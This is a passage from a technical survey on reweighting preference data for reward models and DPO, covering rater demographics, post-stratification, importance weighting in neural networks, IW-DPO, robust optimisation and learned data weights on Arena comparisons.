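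PAIR also takes the target population as given. In *Position*, Eckman and colleagues left open whether that population should be a model's users or everyone the model affects. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) argues that the answer depends on what annotators are for. Representativeness doesn't matter if they only extend the designers' judgement, but if they have authority of their own, they resemble a small legislature and should represent the community.

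### How much demographics explain

Real rater data give an idea of which bias values are plausible. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, measured how much of the disagreement about the same item a single trait, such as gender or country, can explain. A single trait explained at most 1.7% of the disagreement in DICES, where raters judged the safety of chatbot conversations. In two collections of online comments, the maximum was 2.6% (POPQUORN) and 6.2% (D3CODE).

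Even these small percentages can correspond to large gaps between groups. If an item is evenly split and the two groups are equal in size, a trait that explains a fraction $R^2$ of the variance corresponds to a difference of $\sqrt{R^2}$ between the groups' rates of saying yes. That is 13 points for 1.7% and 25 points for 6.2%. In a pool as unbalanced as the nine-label dataset, the average for that item would be off by 2 to 4 points. In PAIR's terms, a gap of 13 to 25 points is a bias of about 0.07 to 0.12, so the upper half of the simulated range corresponds to types that divide people much more sharply than any single trait did in these datasets, though several traits together could explain more.

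Wang and colleagues saw the same contrast between individuals and averages when language models predicted whether someone would find a text offensive. Telling the models that person's demographics hardly improved the individual predictions. But for models without extra training, it reduced the squared error of the average prediction for each text from 0.191 to about 0.13. Averaging cancels out personal quirks but not differences between groups, which favours using rater weights to estimate an average, even if demographics are nearly useless for predicting one person's answer.

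The size of the effect also depends on the task. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of this research, finds that gender, race and politics influence judgements of toxicity but do not consistently explain disagreement about sentiment or word similarity. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) traces some of the polarization in two datasets, including the larger part of DICES, to gender. Raters in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) picked the better action in a described situation, and their choices were stable across nationality, age and gender, though most of them lived in the United States or Britain. Rater weights will probably matter more for prompts about abortion than for requests to shorten an email.

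*DICES Dataset* (2023) cautions that some of the disagreement in its ratings comes from mistakes and badly designed questions rather than sincere differences of belief. Giving a group more weight therefore increases the influence of its errors as well as its views.

In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) come closest to testing whether similar annotators are interchangeable. They split D3CODE's annotators at random into two groups with similar demographics and looked in each for traits and text features that predicted the ratings. Only about half of the effects that passed the cut-off did so in both groups. This is weaker evidence against interchangeability than it looks, because an effect near the cut-off can pass it in one group and miss it in the other by chance.

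The evidence is firmer that the effect of annotators' traits depends on the text. In POPQUORN, no trait had a clear effect by itself once the analysis allowed for differences between individuals, but hateful words raised older annotators' ratings more than younger annotators'. Weighting by age could therefore change the labels for comments full of slurs without changing the others.

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found wide differences in preferred responses within every country, so weighting by country would not account for much of the disagreement. They also found that ordinary sampling from a model often produces four candidate responses with similar values. If someone who writes about a loss gets only secular replies, religious raters can't show that they would have preferred a spiritual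 one, and giving those raters more weight doesn't help. For their later dataset, Community Alignment, they prompted a model to write deliberately different responses.

Even the right weights can only change whose preferences dominate the average. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that the standard preference model assumes all annotators share one preference. PRISM is a dataset of 1,500 people's conversations with 21 language models. In it, the most popular model among Americans had only a 45% chance of being a participant's first choice when shown with three others.

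### When raters and prompts are linked

In PAIR, both types of annotator labelled every tweet, so reweighting the annotators did not change the mix of tweets. Feedback from users is different, because the person who rates a response usually wrote the prompt. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield et al., 2024), participants chose their own topics. Women brought up gender and LGBTQ+ issues more than men did, and older people asked more about elections and travel. Of the links tested between identity and topic, 11% were significant at a level where chance alone would produce about 1%. Giving older participants more weight would therefore also increase the share of prompts about elections.

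If $g$ is the rater's group and $q(g\mid x)$ is the share of group $g$ among those who rate prompts of type $x$, the full weight has two factors:

$$w(x,g)=\frac{\mu_{\text{target}}(x)}{\mu_{\text{data}}(x)}\times\frac{q_{\text{target}}(g\mid x)}{q_{\text{data}}(g\mid x)}.$$

The first corrects the mix of prompts, and the second corrects the mix of raters within each type of prompt. In the invented example below, the data already have the right mix of prompts, 60% coding and 40% health, but 70% of the ratings come from people under 40. The team wants each age group to supply half of the ratings for each type of prompt.

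| Cell | Data | Weighted by age only | Raked to both margins | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, under 40 | 50% | 35.7% | 39.1% | 30% |
| Coding, 40 or over | 10% | 16.7% | 20.9% | 30% |
| Health, under 40 | 20% | 14.3% | 10.9% | 20% |
| Health, 40 or over | 20% | 33.3% | 29.1% | 20% |

Weighting by age alone corrects the raters' age mix but lowers the share of coding ratings from 60% to 52.4%. Raking gets both the age and coding totals right, but younger people still account for 65% of the weight on coding ratings and only 27% of the weight on health ratings. Only weighting each of the four combinations of age and prompt type reaches the target, and it raises the design effect to 1.48, from 1.19 with age weights alone. Older people's coding ratings, which are 10% of the data and have a weight of 3, account for most of the 1.48.

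Whether an equal split is the right target depends on the team's goal. If older users ask more about health, a team that wants to match its traffic should keep that link, and OpenAI's published table of topics by age could supply the joint shares of age and topic. The team should remove the link if it wants a cross-section of the public to judge every answer.

To learn which correction matters more, an analyst needs several raters on the same prompt. Community Alignment has at least ten raters for each of 2,582 prompts, so the analyst can hold the prompt fixed and see how much reweighting the raters changes the result. PRISM has one rater per prompt, which makes it hard to tell whether a group prefers a different model or just asks different questions.

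Teams that hire their raters can avoid the problem by assigning them to prompts at random. With the same prompts and the same 70% share of younger raters, weighting by age alone would then match the target in all four cells, with a design effect of 1.19.

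## Weights in the training loss of neural networks

In the PAIR experiment, copying the scarcer labels corrected a model's average predictions for offensive language but did little for its yes/no predictions. The statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira had already published a theory in 2000 of when weights in a loss function change what a model learns. Neural networks complicate the theory because they can often fit every record in their training data at once.

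### When weights change the fitted model

Shimodaira studied the case where only the inputs shift. For a reward model, this is prompt shift, with no change in the responses or the judges. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, derives the main result in a few lines. Let $x$ stand for a prompt with two responses. Judges prefer the first response with probability $p_x$, and the model predicts $q_x$. Under a mix $\mu$, the expected loss is

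$$\sum_x \mu(x)\,\big[H(p_x)+\mathrm{KL}(p_x\,\|\,q_x)\big].$$

The entropy $H(p_x)$ measures how divided the judges are and does not depend on the model. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL, is zero when $q_x=p_x$ and positive otherwise. If one setting of the model's parameters makes every prediction correct, that setting minimises the loss for every mix of prompts, and training without weights will find it, given enough data that covers the target.

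In this case weights only add noise. Suppose the longer response wins 60% of comparisons for every prompt type, so a reward model with a single length bonus can represent the true preferences. On the earlier invented dataset of 10,000 comparisons, training with or without weights gives a bonus of about 0.41. The standard error is 0.020 without weights and 0.029 with them, because the design effect of 2.03 also applies to the bonus.

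If no setting of the parameters is right for every prompt, the trained model is a compromise, and the weights determine which prompts it fits best. The single length bonus in the earlier example was such a compromise, and weighting lowered the bonus from 0.43 to 0.04.

Shimodaira also proposed raising each weight to a power $\eta$ between 0 (no weights) and 1 (full weights). Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) call this flattening in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. With $\eta=0.5$, the four weights in the earlier example become 0.50, 0.85, 1.41 and 1.87. Everyday advice then counts for 21% of the loss, between its data share of 10% and its target share of 35%. The length bonus is 0.23, and the design effect falls from 2.03 to 1.25.

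Real reward models can't represent human preferences exactly, but prompt weights matter only where the model has to compromise between different prompts. Suppose that, for the same prompt, judges on average prefer response A to B, B to C, and C to A. No set of scores can reproduce that cycle, and weighting does not change which scores fit best, because all three comparisons share a prompt and therefore a weight.

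A large network has enough parameters to learn a separate rule for each kind of prompt, but it may not have enough data. If it is trained on 4,000 comparisons about programming and 1,000 about everyday advice, it may apply the programmers' preference for long answers to advice as well. Weighting the advice comparisons more heavily should reduce this, but it also makes the network rely more on 1,000 noisy choices.

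### Byrd and Lipton's experiment

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested how much weights affect networks that can fit all their training data. They trained small image networks to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 pictures of each. They weighted the two classes at ratios from 256:1 to 1:256, trained for 1,000 epochs (passes through the data), and recorded how many test images each network classified as dogs.

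The weights strongly affected that share early in training, but the effect faded, and after enough epochs most of the weighted networks were indistinguishable from unweighted ones. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models agreed about a test image, while networks with the same weights but different random starting points agreed 78% of the time. The 82% figure is slightly inflated because Byrd and Lipton first took a majority vote over nine networks for each set of weights, which removes some random disagreement.

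They found the same pattern in text. They trained BERT, a language model from 2018, to detect whether two sentences had the same meaning. With the more extreme weights, the share of pairs it classified as paraphrases took more than 100 epochs to settle, while developers normally train BERT on such a task for three or four epochs.

When Byrd and Lipton removed most of the training images of one class, the network assigned more test images to the other class. Weighting the loss to compensate did not restore the balance.

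### Why the weights faded

Once a network classifies every training record correctly, it can still lower its loss by making all its scores larger. The logistic loss for a correct answer with margin $z$ is then close to $e^{-z}$, and a weight $w$ changes it to

$$w\,e^{-z}=e^{-(z-\ln w)}.$$

A weight therefore acts like a fixed reduction in the margin. Even a weight of 256 reduces the margin by only 5.5, which matters a lot when margins are around 5 but little when they are in the hundreds.

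The smallest possible example has one cat at position 1 on a line and one dog at −1. A classifier gives each position the score $ax+b$ and calls positive scores cats. If the cat has a weight of 256, the loss is approximately

$$256\,e^{-(a+b)}+e^{-(a-b)},$$

which is lowest at $b=\tfrac12\ln 256\approx 2.77$. The boundary between cats and dogs lies where the score is zero, at $-2.77/a$. When $a$ is 10, the weight has moved the boundary to −0.28, so more of the line counts as cat. When $a$ is 40, the boundary is at −0.07. As $a$ keeps growing, the boundary returns to the midpoint, where it would be without weights.

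The return is slow because the gradient in this example shrinks in proportion to $e^{-a}$. Each increase of 1 in $a$ therefore takes about 2.7 times as many steps as the one before. This fits Byrd and Lipton's observation that the effect of weights began to fade long after the networks had reached perfect training accuracy.

With more records, the boundary approaches the maximum-margin solution, which leaves the widest gap to the nearest records on each side. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) formally explains why weights lose their influence on the boundary. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021) gives a simpler explanation, that weights are equivalent to copies of records, and copies don't change where the widest gap lies. Deleting records can move that gap, which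 explains why discarding data had an effect when weights did not.

### Ways to keep the effect

Anything that stops the scores from growing preserves some of the weights' influence. Byrd and Lipton restored part of that influence by adding an L2 penalty, which raises the loss when the network's parameters are large. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not restore it, because it does not penalise large scores.

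Byrd and Lipton were unhappy with the penalty as a remedy because it makes the strength of the correction depend on a setting that developers choose for other reasons. In the cat and dog example, a penalty that holds $a$ at 10 leaves a shift four times as large as one that lets $a$ reach 40. The weight is 256 in both cases, so an analyst who knows the target exactly still can't tell how far to trust the correction.

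Wang and colleagues instead changed the loss. They kept the logistic loss for wrong answers but made the loss for confident correct answers shrink like $1/z$ rather than $e^{-z}$. In the same example, the boundary then satisfies

$$\frac{256}{(a+b)^2}=\frac{1}{(a-b)^2},$$

which gives $b=\tfrac{15}{17}a$. The boundary lies at −0.88 however large $a$ becomes, so the weight never loses its effect.

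They tested this on two datasets, training each network until it fitted every record. One dataset had ten cats for every dog. The other had photographs of faces in four groups, which ranged from 1,446 images down to 33 in training but were equal in size in the test set. On both datasets, their weighted loss gave higher test accuracy than the weighted standard loss, by as much as 9%. Stopping training early improved accuracy with both losses, and on the faces it removed most of the new loss's advantage.

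With the new loss, the weights have to be tuned instead of calculated as ratios of target share to data share. In a simplified setting, Wang and colleagues proved that weights near the cube of the imbalance give good accuracy, so a group with a tenth as many records would get a weight of about 1,000 instead of 10. In their image experiments, they used powers of 1.5 and 2, the largest that still trained stably. With the Bradley-Terry loss, the difference between two responses' scores also equals the log-odds that judges prefer one to the other. A reward model trained with the new loss would lose this property.

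### Noisy choices and a single epoch

The effect of weights fades only if the network fits every training record and training continues long after that. Preference data seem to fail the first condition because judges disagree. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, had three people judge pairs of answers to questions about engineering and cooking, and found agreement of 69–77%. If two judges agree 73% of the time and all comparisons are equally contentious, each judge picks the more popular response with a probability of 0.84. The ideal difference between the two responses' scores is then about 1.65, so even a weight of 3.5, which is equivalent to reducing that difference by 1.25, has a large effect.

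But label noise keeps the weights effective only if the network doesn't memorise the wrong labels. Most comparisons have a single label, so a large network can fit a mistaken choice as easily as a correct one. Byrd and Lipton tested this by giving 5% of their images the wrong label. The network still learned every label, and the weights still had little effect.

Short training is a better safeguard because it gives the network less chance to memorise the data. If a team trains a reward model for one epoch, the model computes its loss on each record before training on it, so it can't have memorised the choice. If the weights are right, each weighted gradient then equals, on average, the gradient for the target mix. The BERT experiment also supports short training, since its weights still mattered after the usual three or four epochs. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*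 (2024) likewise concludes that weights can influence a network when the number of training steps is limited. None of these experiments used a reward model, but a team could easily test one by comparing weighted and unweighted versions after each epoch.

Weights also make each training step noisier. In the earlier example of a rare prompt type, the design effect was 4.65, so a batch of 64 comparisons gives a gradient about as precise as one from 14 equally weighted comparisons. A team may need larger batches or smaller steps to compensate.

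Resampling records in proportion to their weights avoids very large single steps, but it changes what an epoch means. In the same example, one nominal epoch would show the network each of the 100 rare records about 20 times, and each of the others 0.8 times on average. The network would then have about 20 chances to memorise each record that the weights were meant to emphasise, so putting the weights in the loss is safer for those records.

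### IW-DPO: estimating weights during training

The methods so far assume that the analyst knows the weights. Lodkaew, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Importance Weighting for Aligning Language Models Under Deployment Distribution Shift*, estimate them for DPO from a small validation set of comparisons that come from the target. Their method, IW-DPO, covers shifts in prompts, responses and labels together, so each record's weight is

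$$w=\frac{p_{\text{target}}(x,y_1,y_2,c)}{p_{\text{train}}(x,y_1,y_2,c)}.$$

*Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection* explains that it is better to estimate the ratio of the two probabilities directly. Estimating each probability separately and then dividing tends to work badly, because estimating a whole distribution is hard. The logistic regression behind propensity weights is one way to estimate the ratio directly.

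Text has too many dimensions for even the direct approach to work well, so IW-DPO first reduces each record to one or two numbers from the model under training. DPO gives a response the implied reward

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

which is positive if the model has become more likely to write the response than the reference model is. The constant $\beta$ sets the scale. One version of IW-DPO uses only the DPO loss of each record, and the other uses the pair of rewards.

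Suppose the loss version is applied to two groups of records, and 60% of training records have a low loss and 40% a high one, while the shares in the validation set are 80% and 20%. The low-loss records get a weight of 0.80/0.60, or 1.33, and the high-loss records get 0.20/0.40, or 0.5. This is post-stratification with the model's own loss as the auxiliary variable. With 200 validation records, the weight of 0.5 would have a standard error of 0.07.

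The pair of rewards contains more information than the loss, which depends only on the difference between them. For example, a record with rewards of 2 and 1 has the same loss as one with rewards of −1 and −2. The loss version must therefore give both records the same weight, but the reward version can give them different weights. In Lodkaew and colleagues' experiments, the reward version separated relevant from irrelevant records more clearly.

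The rewards and losses used to compute the weights depend on the model, and the model depends on the weights. *Rethinking Importance Weighting for Deep Learning under Distribution Shift* (Fang, Lu and colleagues) calls this a circular dependency. IW-DPO handles it by recalculating the weights during training. If the model starts as a copy of the reference model, every reward is zero and every loss is 0.69, so the first weights contain no information about the target.

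The weights make the average loss on the training data equal the average loss on the target, apart from estimation error, but the training step can still be wrong because training uses the gradient, which can differ between records with the same loss. For example, a coding comparison and a cooking comparison with the same loss can move the parameters in different directions. IW-DPO therefore needs its own version of the condition on selection within cells, which is that the training data and the target must have the same average gradient among records with the same loss or rewards.

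### Three shifts and one about prompts

Lodkaew and colleagues tested IW-DPO in three scenarios. In each, the training data mixed relevant and irrelevant records, and the target contained only relevant ones.

| Scenario | Training data | Target | What mainly shifts | Gain over DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | Helpful responses, some harmful and some harmless | Helpful and harmless responses | Responses | Larger |
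| Science | Science and science-fiction prompts | Science | Prompts | Larger |
| Culture | Labels reflecting American and Indian culture | Labels reflecting Indian culture | Labels | Smaller |

The win rate improved by about 4% over standard DPO across the scenarios. Only the science scenario was built around prompts, and even there the responses would change with the questions. The overall figure is therefore weak evidence of how much a developer would gain by correcting a mix of tasks.

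The weaker result for culture is plausible given how the method works. If an American annotator and an Indian annotator choose differently between the same two responses, there is no reason to expect a lower loss on the Indian label from a model that has not yet learned the Indian preference. The model has to learn part of the difference before its loss can identify the relevant records.

Performance also declined as the shift became more severe, perhaps partly because fewer of the training records were relevant. If a fraction $f$ of the training records is relevant and the target contains only relevant records, perfect weights are $1/f$ for relevant records and zero for the rest. The design effect is $1/f$, so if 10% of 10,000 comparisons are relevant, the effective sample size is 1,000. Training with perfect weights would do no better than training on those 1,000 records alone.

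Filtering is therefore an important comparison, because a team that knows which forum each question came from can drop the science fiction without estimating any weights. IW-DPO is more useful when no field in the dataset marks the relevant records, or when the target contains both kinds in a different proportion. The choice of density-ratio estimator made little difference in the tests, so a team could start with a simple one.

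### Correcting for changing responses

IW-DPO assumes a fixed target, but in reinforcement learning the target changes during training. The language model starts by writing responses like those the judges compared, then changes as it learns to score highly. The reward model becomes less accurate on the new responses, and its scores can keep rising while quality falls, a problem called overoptimisation.

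Ackermann and colleagues correct the reward model with weights on responses. If $\pi_1$ wrote the original responses and $\pi_i$ is the current model, the weight for a pair is

$$w=\frac{\pi_i(y_1\mid x)\,\pi_i(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_1(y_1\mid x)\,\pi_1(y_2\mid x)}.$$

The probability of the prompt appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels out, as does the probability of the label. The method therefore does not change the mix of prompts, and a team that also wants to correct that mix has to multiply by a prompt weight. Response weights have an advantage over prompt weights because a language model can calculate the probability of any response, so the team does not have to estimate the ratio from samples.

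The ratios can be very large because a response's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or parts of words). If the new model gives every token a 5% higher probability in a pair of 106-token responses, the length in Ackermann's chatbot experiment, the pair's weight is $1.05^{212}$, or about 31,000.

Ackermann and colleagues therefore used a version of the ratio that can't exceed 10 and raised it to the power 0.001 to flatten it. The largest possible weight is $10^{0.001}$, or 1.002, and a pair that the new model is $e^{100}$ times less likely to write still has a weight of 0.90. They describe the exponent as roughly equivalent to averaging the ratio over tokens, but averaging over 106 tokens would require an exponent of about 0.009.

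After every 100,000 training samples, the team retrained the reward model on the original comparisons with new weights, then continued training the language model. A larger reward model supplied the preference labels and judged the results. On summaries of Reddit posts, the win rate against reference summaries rose from 62.9% with standard reinforcement learning to 73.6%, averaged over three runs. With GPT-4.1 nano as both labeller and judge, it rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

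The weights may deserve only a small part of the credit. The method also changes the penalty that keeps the language model near its starting point, so that after each round the penalty refers to the latest model instead of the original. A separate test, with one run per row, shows how much this matters:

| Variant | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 59.6% |
| Restarting part of the training algorithm | 60.0% |
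| New penalty, original reward model | 67.5% |
| Full method, reward model retrained once | 68.6% |
| Full method, reward model retrained twice | 71.7% |

The new penalty alone accounts for 7.9 of the 12.1 points. The remaining 4.2 points could come from the weights, from chance, or from retraining, since a second reward model makes different mistakes that the language model has not yet learned to exploit. The test did not include a reward model retrained with equal weights. In another test, raising the exponent from 0.001 to 0.01 made the weights much less equal but only changed the win rate from 74.4% to 74.3%. Standard training had a win rate of 64.4%.

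*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen et al., 2025) applies a similar correction to DPO and related methods, and clips the ratios to limit them. Both approaches still depend on the dataset's coverage. If the old model almost never produced responses in the style that the new one tends to produce, the dataset will probably contain no such examples to upweight, even though the ratio is always defined because a language model gives every possible response some probability.

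### Training for an unknown target

A developer who can't predict the target can instead train for the worst case within limits. In *distributionally robust* optimization, the developer chooses a distance $\rho$ and minimises the highest expected loss among all distributions $Q$ within that distance of the training data $P$:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{Q:\,D(Q,P)\le\rho}\;\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell_\theta].$$

*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) applies this to DPO. It mainly addresses variation in preferences by region, demographic group and time, which prompt weights can't correct. One of its two algorithms measures $D$ by the Wasserstein distance, which reflects how far records would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The second uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

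When distance is measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the worst case weights each training record in proportion to $e^{\ell_i/\tau}$, where $\ell_i$ is the record's loss and $\tau$ gets smaller as the permitted distance grows. The records that the model predicts worst therefore receive the most weight. The developer doesn't specify target shares.

Giving more weight to records with higher loss can help with a neglected kind of prompt, but it also magnifies the effect of labelling mistakes. With $\tau=1$, a record whose chosen response scores one point below the rejected one gets 2.7 times the weight of a record where it scores one point above. The extra weight is useful if the choice reflects a minority's real preference but harmful if the judge clicked the wrong button, and the loss alone isn't enough to tell which happened.

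*Leveraging Robust Optimization for LLM Alignment Under Distribution Shifts* draws on information beyond the loss to train on preference data written partly by language models. Classifiers score how well each record matches the distribution that people prefer, and the robust training then uses these scores.

For prompts, a developer can limit the worst case to a few plausible mixes of whole prompt types. Individual mistakes then largely average out within each type. In this invented example, two reward models have different average losses, and the two mixes are the data and target shares from the earlier four-type example:

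| | Programming | Factual questions | Writing | Everyday advice | Loss under data mix | Loss under target mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.540 | 0.623 |
| Model B | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.575 | 0.597 |

Model B has the lower worst-case loss, 0.597 against 0.623, so a developer who wants to guard against the worst case would choose it. If traffic matches the data, model B's loss will be 0.035 higher than the other model's. Shimodaira's result also applies here. If one model could predict every type as well as possible, it would be the best choice under both mixes.

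### When the target has no comparisons

Reweighting and robust training both start from existing comparisons. Karouzos and colleagues studied the harder case where the developer has preference data for one domain and only prompts and ordinary responses for another. Their three tests moved from summaries of Reddit posts to summaries of news articles, from engineering questions to cooking questions, and from prompts about cybercrime to prompts about violence. Coverage fails completely here because reweighting comparisons about Reddit posts cannot produce comparisons about news, so the team tried other remedies and did not test reweighting.

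One remedy was supervised fine-tuning (training a model to imitate example responses) on data from the new domain. Another was to create artificial comparisons. A larger model answered each prompt from the new domain, and the team marked its answer as preferred and the dataset's original response as rejected.

Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned only on Reddit summaries had a 36% win rate against the human-written news summaries. Adding news examples raised it to 57%, and fine-tuning on the larger model's answers raised it to 83%. Adaptation strategy often mattered more than the choice between DPO and its competitors.

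The 83% partly reflects the design of the test. The artificial comparisons always mark the original response as the loser, and in the evaluation a language model judges whether the trained model's answer beats an original response. A model that has learned to imitate the larger one should do well on that measure whether or not people would agree with the judge. The drop between domains is also an imperfect measure of shift. Before this training, Llama's win rate was 29 points lower on news than on Reddit, perhaps because the news summaries were harder to beat.

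In the move from engineering to cooking questions, the differences between domains were usually small and favoured cooking about as often as engineering. Weights may therefore have little to correct when the topic changes but the site is similar.

The artificial comparisons also reduced the variety of the models' summaries, a problem known as mode collapse. A win rate based on single responses does not measure this, but someone who asks for five different drafts would notice it.

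## Learned weights on Arena's preference data

Karouzos and colleagues had no comparisons from the new domain. A team with a few thousand can use them to choose weights, even without knowing any of the target shares. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) tune the weights of comparisons in a large pool to minimize the loss, on a small target set, of a reward model trained on that pool.

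Post-stratification and IW-DPO's density-ratio weights are meant to make the training data resemble the target, but learned weights don't have to do that. If comparisons about cooking happened to make a model better at judging chemistry answers, tuning the weights would raise theirs, even though post-stratification to a chemistry target would give them none.

The target set replaces margins, so nobody has to name the traits on which the data and the target differ. Nor does anyone have to match one organisation's categories to another's, which caused so much trouble with ChatGPT's usage figures. But a target set takes more work to build, because each comparison needs two responses and a judgement as well as a prompt, whereas margins need only a count of prompts.

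### From a target loss to a weight

Let $\ell_i$ be the loss on training record $i$, $w_i$ its weight and $L'$ the average loss on the target set. The metagradient is the derivative of $L'$ with respect to the weights, taken through the training process. It estimates how much the trained model's target loss would change if a record counted slightly more. For a single training step of size $\alpha$, the new parameters are $\theta'=\theta-\alpha\sum_i w_i\nabla\ell_i(\theta)$, and the chain rule gives

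$$\frac{\partial L'(\theta')}{\partial w_i}=-\alpha\,\nabla L'(\theta')\cdot\nabla\ell_i(\theta).$$

A record should therefore gain weight if a step that reduces its own loss also reduces the target loss. Metagradient descent starts with every weight at 1 and repeatedly moves the weights against the metagradient $g$, replacing any negative weight with zero:

$$w\leftarrow\max(0,\;w-\eta\,g).$$

The reward model with a single length bonus shows how this differs from post-stratification. In the invented dataset of 10,000 comparisons, the longer response wins 60.5% of the time, but in the target it wins 51%. After unweighted training, a smaller bonus would lower the target loss. Comparisons won by the shorter response push the bonus down, so they all gain weight, while those won by the longer response all lose weight. Once votes for shorter responses have 1.47 times the weight of the others,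 the bonus is 0.04, the same as with post-stratification.

The two methods produce different weighted data, however. Post-stratification gives every programming comparison a weight of 0.25, so longer responses still win 70% of them. The learned weights reduce that figure to 61%, because they can change the balance of recorded preferences within a cell, which prompt weights never do.

### Training in segments

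Computing a metagradient requires the model's state at every training step, in reverse order. Real training takes so many steps that storing every state would use too much memory. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) describes a method that saves a few states and reruns the training between them to recover the others. By its formulas, a run of 1,024 steps could need roughly 64 saved states and 2,048 extra steps.

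Older methods avoided the problem by estimating a record's effect over only one training step. *Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels* (2025) describes a 2018 method that used the single-step formula above and a 2019 method that learned a function to compute a record's weight from its training loss. A single step misses a record's later effects, such as changing what the model learns from other records.

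Driss and colleagues compromise by cutting each run into $K$ segments. They train for one segment, compute how the weights in that segment affected the target loss at its end, update the weights and continue. After the last segment, they restart from the original model but keep the learned weights. One epoch on 155,577 comparisons, in batches of 128, takes about 1,215 steps. Splitting it into ten segments of about 122 steps allows ten weight updates per run, instead of the one allowed by differentiating through the whole run.

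They found that very short segments did significantly worse. They compared whole-run updates with single-step ones on a pool of 30,000 comparisons. After at least four runs, no competing method reached a lower loss than whole-run updates with the same compute. *Less is More* (2026) also favours making fewer weight updates, each based on a longer stretch of training.

### A weighting rule based on embeddings

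A separate weight for every record is no help with records that arrive later. Driss and colleagues therefore also learn a rule that computes a weight from an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's content. They embed the prompt and both responses, which gives 3 × 1,536 = 4,608 numbers $\phi(z)$ per comparison, and set

$$w(z)=\log\big(1+e^{\,a\cdot\phi(z)+b}\big).$$

The formula keeps every weight positive. A score $a\cdot\phi(z)+b$ of 0.54 gives a weight of 1, a score of 3 gives about 3, and a score of −2 gives 0.13. The formula has 4,609 parameters, regardless of how many records it weights. In a test on 45,000 Arena comparisons plus up to 2,000 from the target domain, it did about as well as learning a separate weight for each record.

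A logistic regression on the same embeddings would produce propensity weights, so a team could compare the two approaches on identical features. The learned rule's inputs include the responses, so its weights can depend on more than the prompt. If the embedded text puts the preferred response first, as the training records do, the rule can also learn to give more weight to certain choices.

### The Arena experiments

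The training pool came from two public releases of votes by Arena's visitors. Driss and colleagues dropped ties and multi-turn conversations, which left 155,577 comparisons and no follow-up questions. LMArena (2025), as Arena was then called, reports that recent prompts were in over 100 languages, with slightly more than half in English.

Most experiments trained a reward model with 0.5 billion parameters for one epoch per run, short enough for weights to keep their effect. There were two targets:

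| Target | Prompts | Who or what decided the better response | For tuning | For testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Sophisticated, specialised prompts from Arena | Arena visitors | 3,000 | 547 |
| STEM | Science, coding and mathematics from HelpSteer3 and Tulu 2.5 | Annotators with relevant qualifications or experience, or mathematical correctness | 6,796 | 6,796 |

Another 100 comparisons determined when to stop.

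Without weights, the model trained on the full pool had a loss of 0.6631 on the STEM test set. Learned weights lowered it to 0.5572. A model that always gives both responses a 50% chance has a loss of 0.693, so unweighted training barely beat guessing. With learned weights, the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigned to the better response rose from 51.5% to 57.3%.

A separate experiment compared learned weights with data selection, which amounts to weighting with only zeros and ones. The selection methods estimated each record's effect on the target loss and kept the records with the best scores. TRAK, the strongest of them, reached a loss of 0.619 by keeping 90% of the pool, while learned weights reached 0.578. Driss and colleagues describe 0.578 as 15% below unweighted training, which implies an unweighted loss of about 0.68. The other experiment put the same baseline at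 0.6631, so details of the procedure can shift the loss by nearly 0.02. Learned weights beat TRAK by 0.041 here and by 0.025 to 0.033 on three other pools, but each selection result comes from a single run.

When the methods kept only 10% of the pool, all of them had losses above 1, far worse than guessing. Shorter responses won 40% of comparisons in the full pool but 81% of those kept by TracIn, another selection method. Like the learned weights in the length example, TracIn's scores depend on which response won, so they can distort the preferences in the data. Driss and colleagues say they haven't shown that the length skew caused the high losses.

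### Using target data for training instead

A few thousand expert comparisons could also go straight into training. Driss and colleagues used 33,000 Arena comparisons and various budgets of STEM pairs to compare three options: training on all the STEM pairs, using them all to tune the weights, or tuning on 250 and training on the rest. With a quarter of the STEM pairs, for example, the third option meant tuning on 250 and training on about 1,450. This split had the lowest test loss at every budget.

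This is useful advice for a team with little good data, but it doesn't show that tuning can replace training on the target domain. Part of the gain could come just from giving the STEM pairs in the training pool more influence. They made up only about 4% of the pool in the quarter-budget split, and no arm tested this possibility by giving them all the same higher weight, such as 5 or 10.

The transfer experiments have the same gap. Driss and colleagues learned weights with the 0.5-billion-parameter model on 45,000 Arena comparisons and 5,000 STEM pairs, then used those weights to train models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters for one epoch. The weighted models beat unweighted ones at every size. The embedding rule also worked on the full Arena pool, which was about 3.5 times as large and contained records that were not used to learn the rule. These results suggest that a team could do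 the many training runs needed for tuning on a small model. But embeddings can probably separate competition maths problems from typical Arena prompts, so the rule may have succeeded largely by identifying the 5,000 STEM pairs.

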